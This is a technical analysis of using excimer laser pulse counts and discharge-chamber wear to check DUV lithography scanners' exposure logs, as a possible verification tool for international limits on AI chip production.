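# Excimer laser pulse counts as a check on DUV lithography scanner logs

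## The scanner, its laser and the record to be checked

Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers, the thin discs that chipmakers later cut into chips. The printing machine, called a scanner, gets its light from an excimer laser, a gas laser that fires in very short pulses. The laser is a separate unit with its own controller, and it usually comes from a different company than the scanner. It keeps a running count of the pulses it has fired. The scanner keeps an exposure log, a record of the wafers it has printed.

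If governments agreed to limit the production of AI chips, the body checking compliance (the inspectorate) would need to know what the scanners in each chip factory, or fab, had printed. Its first evidence would be the exposure log, which would come from the operator, the chipmaker being checked. The inspectorate could compare that log with a pulse count from the laser, which might show whether the log is complete. This check appears to be untested in public, and it depends on several steps, any of which could fail.

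### How a scanner prints a wafer

A lithography machine is essentially a projector, according to *Lithography principles*, an introduction by the Dutch scanner maker ASML. Light passes through a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and lenses shrink the image onto the wafer. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2009, the American laser maker's annual report, describes the mask, or reticle, as a glass plate with the negative of the pattern etched into a layer of chrome. Before exposure, the operator coats the wafer with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light strikes it.

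A scanner prints the wafer one small rectangle, called a field, at a time. A field measures at most 26 by 33 millimetres and may hold one large chip or many small ones. The scanner illuminates only a narrow slit of the field at once and moves the mask and the wafer in opposite directions, so that the slit sweeps the pattern across the field. Each point receives many pulses as the slit passes over it. Their total energy per unit of area is the dose, which the operator sets to suit the photoresist. When the sweep ends, the machine moves the wafer and prints the next field. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly a hundred full-size fields.

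After the exposure, the operator develops the photoresist, etches away the exposed or unexposed material, cleans and measures the wafer, and later sends it back for the next layer to be patterned on top. Cymer put the number of further layers at 30 to 50, depending on the chip, within a process of several hundred steps. For the finest layers, chipmakers may split a single pattern over two or more exposures, which is called double or multiple patterning. The useful unit is therefore the wafer pass, meaning the exposure of one wafer for one patterning step. A finished wafer has been through dozens of passes, often on several scanners, so even a perfect log from one machine records passes rather than finished wafers.

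Fabs choose the wavelength of light for each layer based on how fine its features are. Krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers emit at 248 nanometres and argon fluoride (ArF) lasers at 193. The shorter wavelength prints smaller features, down to 38 nanometres according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light, which comes from molten tin droplets and involves no excimer laser. They print the most complex foundation layers of leading-edge chips, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. DUV scanners still print many of the other layers on the same wafers.

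Three companies make DUV scanners: ASML in the Netherlands, and Nikon and Canon in Japan. The light sources come mainly from two companies, Cymer and Gigaphoton. Cymer, based in San Diego and now owned by ASML, reported in 2009 that it supplied all three scanner makers and that its units made up a substantial majority of the DUV sources in use worldwide. Gigaphoton is a Japanese company that succeeded Komatsu in the business. *Gigaphoton Reaches Milestone*, a trade-press report on the shipment of its 1,000th lithography laser, traces the product line back to a 1987 Komatsu model.

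### How the laser makes a pulse

An excimer laser uses a mixture of a noble gas (here argon or krypton), a halogen (here fluorine) and, as RP Photonics' *Excimer lasers* explains, helium or neon as a buffer. The mixture fills the discharge chamber, which contains a pair of electrodes.

Argon and fluorine do not ordinarily bond. A high-voltage discharge lasting some nanoseconds excites the atoms, which then pair up into molecules called excimers (short for "excited dimers") that hold together only while excited. After a few nanoseconds, the molecule releases its energy as ultraviolet light and falls apart. One benefit, according to SPIE's *Excimer Lasers*, an extract from an optics handbook, is that the molecules cannot reabsorb the light once they have separated.

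It also means that the light stops almost as soon as the current does. Each flash needs a new discharge, so the laser's output is a series of separate events that a controller can count. Makers call each flash a pulse or a shot.

The raw light covers too wide a band of wavelengths for a lithography lens, which would focus each wavelength at a slightly different depth. *Laser unit management system* (2019), a US patent on collecting data from lithography lasers, describes how the laser narrows the band. At one end of the chamber, the light passes through a prism that widens the beam, then hits a grating that sends only a narrow range of wavelengths back along the same path. Turning the prism changes the angle at which the light hits the grating, and so changes the wavelength. At the other end, a partly reflecting mirror sends some of the light back through the gas and lets the rest out towards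 the scanner.

Narrowing the spectrum reduces the laser's power. In 2003 Cymer introduced a design with two chambers. The first makes a weak pulse with a very narrow spectrum and the second amplifies it, so each pulse of light requires a discharge in both chambers. Cymer's range in 2009 ran from older single-chamber models at 1,000 pulses a second to two-chamber models at 6,000. The fastest delivered 60 or 90 watts, which is 10 or 15 millijoules a pulse.

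### Trigger, burst and pause

The scanner controls when the laser fires. According to the patent, a charger first fills a capacitor to a voltage set by an energy controller. The scanner's controller then sends a trigger signal to the laser's controller. The trigger operates a switch that releases the stored charge to the electrodes, and the gas emits a pulse. Beam splitters divert part of the pulse to two instruments, one that measures its energy and one that measures its spectrum. The energy controller uses the energy reading to correct the voltage for later pulses, because the scanner has to deliver the same dose to every field.

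Each exposure therefore involves two machines. The scanner sends a command, and the laser discharges and measures the light it emits. The laser normally fires only when triggered, so its count depends in that sense on the scanner's commands, but separate hardware counts the actual discharges.

The laser fires in bursts, and one burst normally covers one field. It fires without a break while the slit sweeps the field, at a rate the patent gives as several hundred to several thousand pulses a second, then stops until the next field is in position. A wafer pass is therefore a long series of bursts with short pauses between them.

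Some laser pulses never reach a wafer. The patent describes "adjustment oscillation", in which the laser fires before the first wafer to settle its output, with no light falling on any wafer. A relatively long pause follows, then the bursts for the first wafer, then another round of adjustment before the second. The adjustment firing may also come in bursts, which may vary in length. Calibration, gas changes and service work use pulses too. A total pulse count includes all these non-wafer pulses as well as the pulses that expose wafers.

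### What the exposure log holds, and why an inspectorate might doubt it

The exposure log is the scanner's own record of wafers, fields, doses and times. Formats differ between makers and models, but much of the content is information any scanner needs to expose a wafer correctly: an identifier for the wafer, which mask to use, a map of the fields and a dose for each field. The scanner's software can store all of this with the time.

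In the patent's scheme, the scanner sends the laser two identifiers, one for the wafer and one for the individual scan (one sweep over one field). The laser's controller stores them on a server with its own measurements from the same moment. The server also holds a log of the laser's operation, which can include the number of each shot and the total to date. A chipmaker with such records could trace a faulty chip back to the pulses that printed it. The patent describes a design and does not show how many installed machines work this way.

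An operator normally has good reason to keep an accurate log, because engineers use it to find faults. A limit on production would give the operator a reason to falsify some of the entries. The operator controls the scanner, the fab's network and the staff who maintain both, so it could delete the entries for a night shift, hand over an edited copy, or describe a scanner as idle while it was running. It could also record the quantities correctly but misdescribe the product, because a scanner prints whatever pattern the mask carries, and a mask's identifier in a log does not reveal the pattern. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists "doctoring logs" as a way to evade inspections of data centres. For chip factories it lists concealing manufacturing capability instead, but a fab's operator could doctor logs too.

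### What proposals for AI agreements say about fabs

Fabs are worth looking at because there are few of them. AI chips come from a narrow supply chain, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, argues for keeping it narrow, partly because inspectors would have fewer sites to watch.

Most of the proposals focus on the building or the finished chip. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to put an upper limit on how many chips it can make, and could sample chips partway through production. That limit doesn't show how heavily the operator has used the machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to confirm that a fab has the capacity it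 claims and makes nothing unauthorized. They rate this as highly feasible and expect it to take less than a year to prepare.

Later work adds more specific rules for fabs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions a maximum number of chips, or a restriction to authorized designs, as terms that inspections could verify. It also lists the shutdown of whole fabs, which satellite images and electricity monitoring could confirm. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise cites electricity monitoring for this purpose. These methods suit a fab that has shut down completely. In a fab still busy with permitted work, one scanner running when it should be idle would be much harder to pick out from the site's total power draw.

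The most detailed text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article 6 provides for monitoring AI chip production from fabrication onwards, halts production where monitoring is not feasible, and allows for a cap on annual output. The commentary also discusses a ban on all new AI chips, under which inspectors would still have to check that fabs had closed or were making only other kinds of chip. According to the commentary, some of the processes used to make AI chips also produce smartphone chips, but the finished products are easy to tell apart. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist. The commentary singles out EUV among lithography machines.

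A few proposals deal more directly with the equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a hypothetical regime that includes "in-line instrumentation" (measuring devices within the production line) at advanced fabs and declarations of chip-making machines. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the possibility of locking manufacturing equipment to a single approved design, so that any change would need an international representative's consent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would instead enlist the few leading chipmakers and examine their designs and products, partly through independent teardowns.

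*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of critical components that includes "Cymer lasers", Zeiss lenses and EUV machines. Barcodes or radio tags would be used to trace these parts so that nobody could divert them to a secret fab. The proposal would track the laser's location but does not use the data the laser produces. To check production, inspectors would compare a chip registry with "fab output logs", customs papers and purchase records. The output logs are the operator's own records, and a pulse count might provide a check on them.

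*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the broadest comparison so far, sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. Three of the proposals include inspections of fabs and six include some tracking of chip production, but no category covers data from lithography machines or their lasers. Koopmanschap and Barten do argue that tracking chip-making equipment would strengthen controls on fabs if dangerous AI came to need fewer chips.

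Ansari describes cloud companies' metadata and billing records as the most immediately available way to monitor AI computing, because the companies already collect them for commercial reasons. A laser's pulse count, kept for maintenance and in some cases for billing, would be a similar record from one stage earlier, in the chip factory. Ansari also argues that verification hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence.

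### The argument in five premises

The case for using pulse counts as a check on exposure logs runs as follows.

1. **Pulses convert to wafers.** From the fields and doses in an exposure log, an inspectorate can calculate how many pulses the laser should have fired, within a known margin for non-wafer pulses.
2. **Wear confirms the count.** The discharge chamber and other parts age with use at a roughly known rate per pulse, so their condition and replacement history provide a second estimate of the total.
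3. **The count reaches someone outside the fab.** The laser's maker, or another party that the operator does not control, receives the total regularly enough for an inspectorate to obtain it.
4. **The count is independent of the log.** An operator who falsifies the exposure log cannot easily alter the pulse count to match.
5. **A mismatch reveals undeclared use.** When the laser has fired more pulses than the log accounts for, exposures missing from the log are the likeliest explanation, and the surplus is large enough to stand out from ordinary variation.

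## What a pulse counter records and how it converts to wafers

To calculate from an exposure log how many pulses the laser should have fired, an inspectorate has to know what the laser's counter records and how many pulses one wafer pass takes.

### What adds one to the count

The patent *Laser unit management system* describes a laser whose controller adds one to a counter each time it determines that the laser has fired, for example from the scanner's trigger signal. A counter driven by this signal counts commands to fire, so a trigger that produced no light would still add one. The laser also measures the energy of each pulse, and a maker could base the count on that measurement instead. In normal operation the two methods should give almost the same number, because missing pulses would leave parts of the wafer underexposed and the operator would soon notice.

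When the counter reaches a preset number of pulses (the patent suggests 1 million or 6 million), the controller writes an entry to a server. Each entry includes the total number of shots since installation, which the laser unit also stores. On an immersion scanner, which prints fine layers through a film of water between the lens and the wafer, 1 million pulses is about 34 wafers and 6 million is about 200, as calculated below. A fast scanner can expose 200 wafers in less than an hour, so even entries written every 6 million pulses are frequent enough for a comparison over days or months.

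The entries that the laser's maker can open contain the total pulse count but no wafer or scan numbers, so anyone who has only those entries must calculate the number of wafers from the pulse count.

### The laser's total and the counters for its parts

A laser keeps more than one pulse count. *Maintenance Strategy Control System for Gas Discharge Lasers*, a Cymer patent application, describes a controller that counts the pulses since the last service for each of twelve items that wear out, including the laser gas, the discharge chamber, the windows and the high-voltage power supply. The controller also stores a pulse limit for each item in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. To calculate the hours left until an item's next service, it subtracts the count from the limit and divides the result by the laser's recent average pulse rate.

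A part's counter starts again when a technician services or replaces the part, while the laser's total keeps rising. A chamber reading of 5 billion pulses may come from a nearly new laser or from one on its sixth chamber. To check production, the inspectorate needs the laser's total. It could also rebuild that total from the service history by adding the final reading of each old chamber to the current chamber's reading, provided each chamber started from zero.

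The total may not start from zero because, according to the application, it can already include pulses from tests at the laser factory. This does not matter if the inspectorate reads the counter at the start and end of a period and uses only the difference. It would also want a reading whenever a technician replaced the controller or its memory, since the new unit might not continue from the old count.

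The average pulse rate in the Cymer application also needs care, because the controller divides the pulses in an interval, such as two weeks, by only the hours for which the laser had power. A laser that ran heavily for one week and was unpowered for the next would show a high average rate, although it had exposed only a week's worth of wafers. An inspectorate would do better to divide the difference between two pulse totals by the calendar time between them.

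### Two discharges, one pulse

Lasers for immersion scanners generally have two discharge chambers, an oscillator and an amplifier, but their two discharges should count as one pulse. One trigger from the scanner sets off both, and the laser emits a single pulse. The amplifier has to discharge at almost exactly the moment the oscillator's pulse arrives, because excimer molecules are so short-lived. The scanner can't use either discharge alone, because the oscillator's pulse is too weak and the amplifier's own light has too broad a spectrum.

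Each chamber ages by one discharge per pulse, and makers give each a separate lifetime. Gigaphoton's *ArF Light Source Targets Immersion Lithography Tools* (2006), which announced the company's GT61A laser, lists replacement after 20 billion pulses for the oscillator chamber and 30 billion for the amplifier chamber. Both chambers fire for every pulse, so an inspectorate that added their counts would get twice the number of pulses the laser produced.

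Some lasers also split each pulse on its way out. Karlitskaya and Rao, in *Pulse stretcher for ArF immersion lithography reduces speckle*, describe a device that sends part of the light around a series of mirrors and recombines the delayed copies into one long pulse. This lengthens the pulse from a little over 130 nanoseconds to more than 400. At 6,000 pulses a second, the next pulse comes about 167 microseconds later, some 400 times the length of the stretched pulse, so the two stay separate. A counter that works from triggers would count one pulse whether or not the light was split.

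### From pulses to fields

To expose a field, the slit of light has to pass over all of it. The sweep starts when the front edge of the slit reaches one end of the field, and it finishes when the back edge leaves the other end. The wafer therefore travels the length of the field plus the height of the slit, meaning the slit's short side, which lies along the direction of travel. Dividing this distance by the scan speed gives the duration of the burst, and multiplying by the laser's repetition rate gives the number of pulses:

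**Pulses per field = repetition rate × (field length + slit height) ÷ scan speed**

**Pulses per wafer pass = pulses per field × fields per wafer**

The formula assumes that the laser fires at a constant rate for exactly as long as the slit overlaps the field, but the edges of the slit may not be sharp. *Lithographic scanning exposure projection apparatus*, an older patent, describes a slit whose brightness fades towards its edges, which makes the dose more even. In its example, the slit is 8 millimetres high, measured where the light is at half strength, and the blur adds 2 millimetres in total to the height of the lit area. For a 33-millimetre field, the extra travel would add about 5% to the pulse count.

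Each point on the wafer receives only some of the pulses in a burst, because the slit covers only part of the field at a time. The number of pulses that reach each point is the repetition rate × slit height ÷ scan speed, and the older patent uses this relation to set the scan speed. With a 33-millimetre field and an 8-millimetre slit, the laser fires about five times as many pulses per field as any one point receives. The laser's counter records every pulse fired, whereas engineers usually think in pulses per point, because that number determines exposure quality.

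### An immersion scanner

Most of the figures needed to convert pulses to wafers are public for an immersion scanner. Nikon's product page *NSR-S635E* lists a throughput of 275 wafers an hour with 96 fields on each wafer, and a scan speed of 900 millimetres a second with a 120-watt laser. Rokitski, Rafac and colleagues at Cymer describe a laser of that power that fires 6,000 pulses a second at up to 20 millijoules each. The earlier NSR-S620D had a maximum scan speed of 700 millimetres a second, according to Nikon's *LithoVision and SPIE Presentations Focus on Enabling 32 nm Production* (2010).

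The example here uses 800 millimetres a second, midway between the two. For a full-size field, the wafer travels 33 + 8 = 41 millimetres, so:

6,000 × 41 ÷ 800 = 307.5 pulses per field

307.5 × 96 = 29,520 pulses per wafer pass

The slit height is the least certain input, because it comes from the older patent and makers do not appear to publish the figure for current immersion scanners. It has little effect on the result, because the field is much longer than the slit is high. A 5-millimetre slit would lower the result by 7%, and a 10-millimetre slit would raise it by 5%.

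The timing is plausible too. At this speed the laser fires for about 51 milliseconds per field, or 4.9 seconds per wafer. A scanner that exposes 275 wafers an hour spends 13.1 seconds on each, so the laser would fire 38% of the time. The scanner spends the rest moving between fields and changing wafers. Rokitski and colleagues tested their laser firing 10% to 60% of the time, which suggests that Cymer expected customers to work in that range.

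### A check against the service schedule

Cymer (2017) provides a way to test the result. When it announced a longer service interval, the company said its earlier immersion lasers had needed service every 30 billion pulses, or every 7 to 8 months in high-volume fabs. At 29,520 pulses per wafer pass, 30 billion pulses is enough for 1.02 million passes. That is 1.5 to 1.7 million passes a year, or roughly 4,200 to 4,800 a day.

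For comparison, ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* gives 4,600 wafers a day as the record for that immersion scanner, or 1.7 million a year at that rate. The formula is clearly about right, because an error of a factor of three would mean the scanners in Cymer's example were either nearly idle or impossibly fast.

The match is closer than it should be, however, because ASML's figure is a record, while Cymer was describing ordinary service intervals at busy fabs, where scanners also stop for maintenance or wait for wafers. If a typical busy scanner managed three quarters of the record, 30 Bp over seven and a half months would come to about 38,000 pulses per wafer pass, 29% more than the formula gives. Slower scans, more fields per wafer or a large number of non-wafer pulses could explain the difference. Cymer's figure cannot separate these causes, so the check supports the formula only to within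 about a third.

Cymer's figure of 30 Bp over 7 to 8 months averages 1,400 to 1,600 pulses a second, around a quarter of the laser's top rate of 6,000 hertz. Firing nonstop at that top rate, the laser would reach 30 Bp in 58 days. Even in a busy fab, then, the laser is idle for most of the day, because the scanner limits how many pulses it fires.

### A KrF scanner

Fewer figures are public for KrF scanners. Nikon's *NSR-S220D* lists the same maximum field and a throughput of at least 230 wafers an hour at 96 exposures per wafer, but no scan speed. Gigaphoton's *2 kHz KrF Excimer Laser for 0.13 µm Design Rule* describes a laser, since withdrawn from sale, that fires 2,000 pulses a second. The two machines may never have been used together, so an example that combines them is only an illustration.

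The older patent lists exposures of 28 to 35 pulses per point. With a middle value of 32, an 8-millimetre slit and a 2,000-hertz laser, the scan speed is 500 millimetres a second. Each field then takes 164 pulses and each wafer pass about 15,700, just over half the immersion figure. At that rate, a total of 30 Bp would mean 1.9 million wafer passes instead of 1.0 million.

Throughput sets a ceiling on this estimate. At 230 wafers an hour, the scanner spends 15.7 seconds on each wafer, and a 2,000-hertz laser can fire at most 31,300 pulses in that time. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* lists a newer KrF scanner, the NXT:870B, that exposes 400 wafers an hour, or one every 9 seconds. With the same laser, its ceiling would be 18,000 pulses per wafer. A laser with a higher pulse rate would raise the ceiling in proportion. An inspectorate would therefore need to know the laser and scanner model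 for every count, and it could not apply one conversion factor across a whole fab.

### What changes the number of pulses per wafer

The factor also varies on a single machine. The table changes one setting at a time from the immersion example.

| Setting | Pulses per field | Pulses per wafer pass | Wafer passes from 30 Bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 6,000 Hz, 800 mm/s, 96 fields of 33 mm | 308 | 29,500 | 1.02 million |
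| Scan speed 900 mm/s | 273 | 26,200 | 1.14 million |
| Scan speed 700 mm/s | 351 | 33,700 | 0.89 million |
| Scan speed 400 mm/s | 615 | 59,000 | 0.51 million |
| Repetition rate 3,000 Hz | 154 | 14,800 | 2.03 million |
| 125 fields, each 25.3 mm long | 250 | 31,200 | 0.96 million |
| 125 fields, each 33 mm long but narrower | 308 | 38,400 | 0.78 million |

**Dose.** A scanner can deliver a higher dose with stronger pulses or with more of them. The controller in the older patent runs the laser at or near full energy because that allows the fastest scan. When a layer needs more light, the controller slows the scan, so the pulse count rises in step with the dose. When the dose rises from 20 to 25 millijoules per square centimetre, each point receives 35 pulses instead of 28, and the scan speed falls from 286 to 229 millimetres a second. On a 33-millimetre field, that would raise the count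 from 144 pulses to 179.

At low doses, the pulse count per field stops falling with the dose. Once the scanner reaches its top speed, it cannot use fewer pulses, so it lowers the dose by weakening each one. An inspectorate with only the logged dose would need to know the dose at which this happens on each machine.

Alagna, Rechtsteiner and colleagues (2013), in *Excimer-Laser Metrology Improves Lithography Process Control*, used a dose of about 25 millijoules per square centimetre to print contact holes on an immersion scanner. To reach that dose with the 60 pulses per point in the example above, each pulse would have to deliver about 0.87 millijoules to the wafer. That is about 4% of the energy of a 20-millijoule pulse, with the rest lost in the optics. If the laser could not deliver more energy per pulse, a layer needing twice the dose would have to be scanned at half the speed, and the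 count would rise to 59,000 pulses per wafer pass.

Operators sometimes have good reasons to change the scan speed or repetition rate when the dose stays the same. Semiconductor Engineering's *Controlling Speckle Contrast Using Existing Lithographic Scanner Knobs to Understand LWR* (2025) summarizes work by researchers at Samsung, ASML and Sungkyunkwan University on speckle, a grainy interference pattern in laser light that roughens the edges of printed lines. Using the scanner's existing controls, the researchers slowed the scan so that more pulses fitted into the slit, which averaged out some of the speckle. The slower scan also steadied the machine, so they then adjusted the laser's repetition rate to restore the original speckle and measure the two benefits separately.

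The pulse count depends on the ratio of repetition rate to scan speed. Halving the scan speed doubles the count, but halving the repetition rate as well returns it to its original value. Rokitski and colleagues ran their laser at 1,500 to 6,000 pulses a second in a stress test, with pulse energies from 11.6 to 23 millijoules. They state that these conditions cover most cases in high-volume manufacturing. At a given scan speed, the highest of those rates would give four times as many pulses as the lowest.

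Nikon and ASML generally state throughput for a given number of fields per wafer, and that number varies. Nikon's *NSR-S636E* (2024) gives 280 wafers an hour at 96 fields, while Nikon quotes 125 fields for an earlier immersion scanner, the NSR-S621D. The effect on the pulse count depends on the shape of the fields. If the 125 fields are shorter but cover the same total area as the 96, the pulse count per wafer rises by 6% because the slit has to travel its own height past the end of every field. If the fields are narrower but just as long, each one takes as many pulses as a full-width field, and the count rises by 30%.

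The number of pulses per wafer also depends on how the scanner handles fields at the wafer's edge. Ninety-six full-size fields have a combined area of about 82,400 square millimetres, but a 300-millimetre wafer has only 70,700, so some fields must extend past the edge. The scanner uses as many pulses on these partial fields as on complete ones if it sweeps their whole length. Cutting the sweep short saves at most about 14% of the wafer's pulses, because that is the share of the fields' combined area that falls outside the wafer.

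Some layers take two exposures, which would use about twice as many pulses as one if both had the same settings. Karlitskaya and Rao mention double exposure for tall structures.

These variations mean that the fields and doses in an exposure log are not quite enough for the calculation. The inspectorate also needs the size and position of each field, and either the scan speed and repetition rate or a reliable rule for working them out from the dose. The scanner could log all of these values, which would leave uncertainty only about details such as the slit height and the exact start and end of each burst.

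### The fewest pulses a wafer can take

An operator who wanted to expose undeclared wafers without raising the pulse total would have to use fewer pulses per wafer than the log implied. For example, it might record slow scans but run fast ones. The need for an even dose across the field limits how far the operator could reduce the pulse count.

One cause of uneven dose is the edge of the slit. The older patent describes a slit that moves by one twentieth of its height between pulses, so each point should receive 20 pulses. Because of small errors in speed or timing, some points receive 19 and others 21. A difference of one pulse changes the dose by 5%, which leaves visible bands across the field. With 100 pulses per point, the change would be only 1%. An earlier design that the patent discusses used about that many for this reason, but its scan was very slow.

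Blurring the edges of the slit reduces the problem. The patent gives an example with 15 pulses per point and a permitted dose variation of 0.1%. The number of pulses has to be within 0.05 of a whole number if the edge has a simple slope, but any number near 15 works if the edge is smoother.

Pulses also differ slightly in energy. If the differences are random, the relative error in the dose shrinks with the square root of the number of pulses, so a point that receives 25 pulses has twice the relative error of one that receives 100. Rokitski and colleagues, writing from the laser maker's side, say that pulse energy has to be steadier as stages move faster and fewer pulses fall on each area. Another patent, *Scanning Exposure Apparatus And Method Of Manufacturing Device*, describes a scanner whose controller calculates how uneven the exposure will be for a given number of pulses.

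Given a minimum number of pulses per point, the inspectorate can calculate the most wafers that a pulse total could have exposed. Makers do not appear to publish this minimum for current scanners. A minimum of 28, the lowest number in the older patent's table, gives 143.5 pulses per field and about 13,800 per wafer pass. At that rate, 30 Bp could have exposed at most 2.2 million full wafers with the standard 96 fields, a little over twice the number in the immersion example. With a minimum of 15, the maximum would be 4.1 million wafers.

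The dose often makes the real cap lower, because fewer pulses must each carry more energy and the laser's pulse energy has a maximum. If 60 pulses at full energy give 25 millijoules per square centimetre, then 28 give less than 12, which would underexpose the same photoresist. The operator can save almost no pulses on a layer that already uses the laser's full energy, but could save up to a quarter of them on a layer that uses three quarters of it by turning the energy up. To do so, the stage would have to move fast enough or the laser fire more slowly.

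For a busy scanner, time limits the number of wafers more tightly than the pulse total does. Running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, a scanner would expose about 1.5 million wafers in seven and a half months, fewer than the 2.2 million that 30 Bp might allow. The pulse total is more useful as a cap for a scanner that the operator declares idle or lightly used. If the laser fired only 1 Bp over the same period, the scanner could not have exposed more than about 73,000 full wafers at 28 pulses per point.

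### Pulses that expose no wafer

The largest gap in the public evidence is the share of pulses that do not expose wafers. Alagna and colleagues, who worked at the laser maker Cymer, describe software that excludes pulses fired during calibrations and scanner checks so that engineers can match the laser's behaviour to individual wafers. They do not give the share of pulses it excludes, and no public figure seems to exist.

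Gas refills are probably a small part of it. Nikon says Cymer's XLR 640ix laser can run for up to 2 billion pulses between refills, 20 times as many as the older XLA models. At that interval, 30 billion pulses would require 15 refills, compared with 300 on the older models. If each refill involved a million test pulses, which would take nearly three minutes at full rate, refills would account for 0.05% of the total on the newer laser and 1% on the older one.

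The adjustment firing before each wafer could matter much more, because it may happen thousands of times a day. At 6,000 hertz, a tenth of a second of firing is 600 pulses, or 2% of the immersion figure, and half a second is 3,000 pulses, or 10%. Either is possible within a 13-second cycle, and the difference between them amounts to thousands of wafers a month on a busy scanner.

Even if adjustment used a large share of the pulses, the calculation would still work as long as that share stayed constant. If adjustment always took 3,000 pulses per wafer, for example, the conversion factor would rise from about 29,500 to 32,500 pulses per wafer. Firing that varies with the operator's choices is harder to allow for. An operator may run extra calibrations after a repair or while developing a new process, which would add pulses without adding wafers.

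An inspectorate could measure much of this itself. It could read the live counter, watch the scanner expose a batch of 25 wafers with known settings, and read the counter again. Based on the immersion example, the batch should take about 738,000 pulses. Any surplus would reflect pulses fired between wafers, together with any error in the slit height or burst timing. The server entries would be too coarse for this because they come only every million pulses or more. Readings before and after a calibration or gas refill would show how many pulses those procedures use. The inspectorate would have to repeat these measurements for each combination of scanner and laser, and again after an upgrade that changed the speed or the adjustment routine.

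## Chamber wear as a second record of pulses

Someone with enough access could change the pulse total stored in a laser's controller, but wear in the discharge chamber is harder to fake. Each pulse removes a little material from the chamber's electrodes, so an inspectorate could in principle examine a used chamber and estimate how many times it had fired. To do this, the inspectorate would need wear to increase consistently with pulse count, and it would need to know how many pulses a chamber can fire before it wears out.

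### What wears out

In each discharge, fast ions and electrons strike the electrodes and erode them. Cymer's 2010 patent *Extendable electrode for gas discharge laser* describes this erosion as the usual limit on the working life of such lasers. The gap between the electrodes widens until the laser no longer performs well enough and the chamber needs new electrodes.

The two electrodes wear differently. According to *Method of and Apparatus for Extending Electrode Life in a Laser Chamber* (2021), a patent application, the cathode (negative electrode) erodes, while an anode (positive electrode) made of the right material grows a protective crust called a reef. The reef keeps the anode's surface roughly where it was when new. But some ArF oscillator chambers perform badly with a reef-forming anode, and without the reef the anode can erode much faster than the cathode. An examiner would therefore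 need to know the type of chamber before deciding which electrode to measure.

Ultraviolet light also damages the optical parts, including the chamber's windows and the prisms and grating that narrow the spectrum. A Gigaphoton patent application, *Training Data Creation Method, Machine Learning Method, Consumable Management Device* (2023), uses the number of pulses since replacement as the basic measure of this damage. For lasers whose pulse energy varies widely, it suggests adding up the pulse energies or their squares. By the squared measure, a 15-millijoule pulse does 2.25 times the damage of a 10-millijoule pulse, although the counter adds one for each. Optical wear is therefore a poor record of pulses on a laser that runs at several energies.

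### How the controller compensates

As the electrodes wear, the pulses get weaker. Stale gas has the same effect, because the discharges use up fluorine and create impurities. The scanner still needs the right energy from every pulse, so the laser's controller makes up the loss in stages, which the Gigaphoton application describes:

1. The controller raises the voltage that drives the discharge.
2. When the voltage reaches the end of its range, the controller injects more gas to raise the pressure in the chamber.
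3. When more pressure no longer helps, the controller stops the laser and replaces all the gas.
4. The laser fires without exposing wafers while the controller finds the pressure that restores its performance.

Fresh gas doesn't repair worn electrodes, so this starting pressure slowly rises from one refill to the next. The chamber's life ends when the pressure reaches the maximum allowed, though it may end sooner if the pulse energy becomes unsteady or the spectrum too wide.

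An inspectorate should ideally take readings just after a refill, when the voltage and pressure mostly reflect the state of the chamber. It would have to compare readings at the same pulse energy, since a stronger pulse also requires more voltage.

### Predicting how long a chamber will last

The Gigaphoton application describes two problems with replacing parts at a fixed pulse count. Individual parts vary, so a technician may remove a chamber that had plenty of life left, or a chamber may fail early and stop the production line. Field engineers currently predict the end of a part's life from experience, based on how gas pressure and other readings have changed as the pulse count rose.

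The application proposes to train a neural network for this job. The laser sends its pulse count, voltage, gas pressure, pulse energy and spectral width to a management computer. When a technician replaces a part, a server collects the readings from that part's whole life and uses them as training data. In one example, the system stores one set of readings a day for a chamber that lasts 500 days, which gives 500 data points.

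Each data point needs a label for how worn the chamber was at the time. The application uses ten levels and works them out separately for each measure:

- **Pulse count.** The chamber's first tenth of pulses is level 1 and its last tenth is level 10.
- **Voltage.** The levels run from the voltage of the newly fitted chamber up to the maximum allowed, which is between 17.5 and 20 kilovolts.
- **Gas pressure.** The levels run from the pressure in the newly fitted chamber up to the maximum allowed, based on the starting pressure after each refill.

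The highest of the levels becomes the label. In the application's example, a chamber at level 5 by pulse count, 6 by pressure and 7 by voltage gets the label 7. Voltage and pressure fluctuate, so the system may average them over a week or so.

The trained network estimates the level of a chamber still in use. The server then multiplies the chamber's pulse count by ten and divides by the level to predict its total life. A chamber that has reached level 7 after 35 billion pulses (Bp) would have a predicted life of 50 Bp, with 15 Bp remaining.

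An inspectorate would want to reverse this calculation to estimate pulses from wear, but the method isn't designed for that. The pulse count is one of its inputs, so the result partly depends on the number the inspectorate wants to check. If an operator changed the count in the example from 35 to 21 Bp, and the voltage and pressure still put the chamber at level 7, the predicted life would fall to 30 Bp. That might look suspicious, but some chambers with accurate counts also wear out early.

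The inspectorate could leave out the count and use only voltage and pressure, but it would then need to know how long that particular chamber would have lasted, which varies from chamber to chamber. Even for a chamber certain to last 60 Bp, each of the ten levels covers 6 Bp, or about 200,000 wafer passes at the immersion rate of 29,520 pulses per pass. A busy scanner takes about six weeks to make that many passes. The application describes a finer version with fractional levels, which would reduce the rounding but not the variation between chambers.

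One version doesn't use the voltage until it passes a threshold, such as 17.5 kilovolts for a chamber with a 19-kilovolt limit. The voltage level starts at 6 at that threshold. Earlier in a chamber's life, this version would use only the pulse count unless the pressure gave a higher level.

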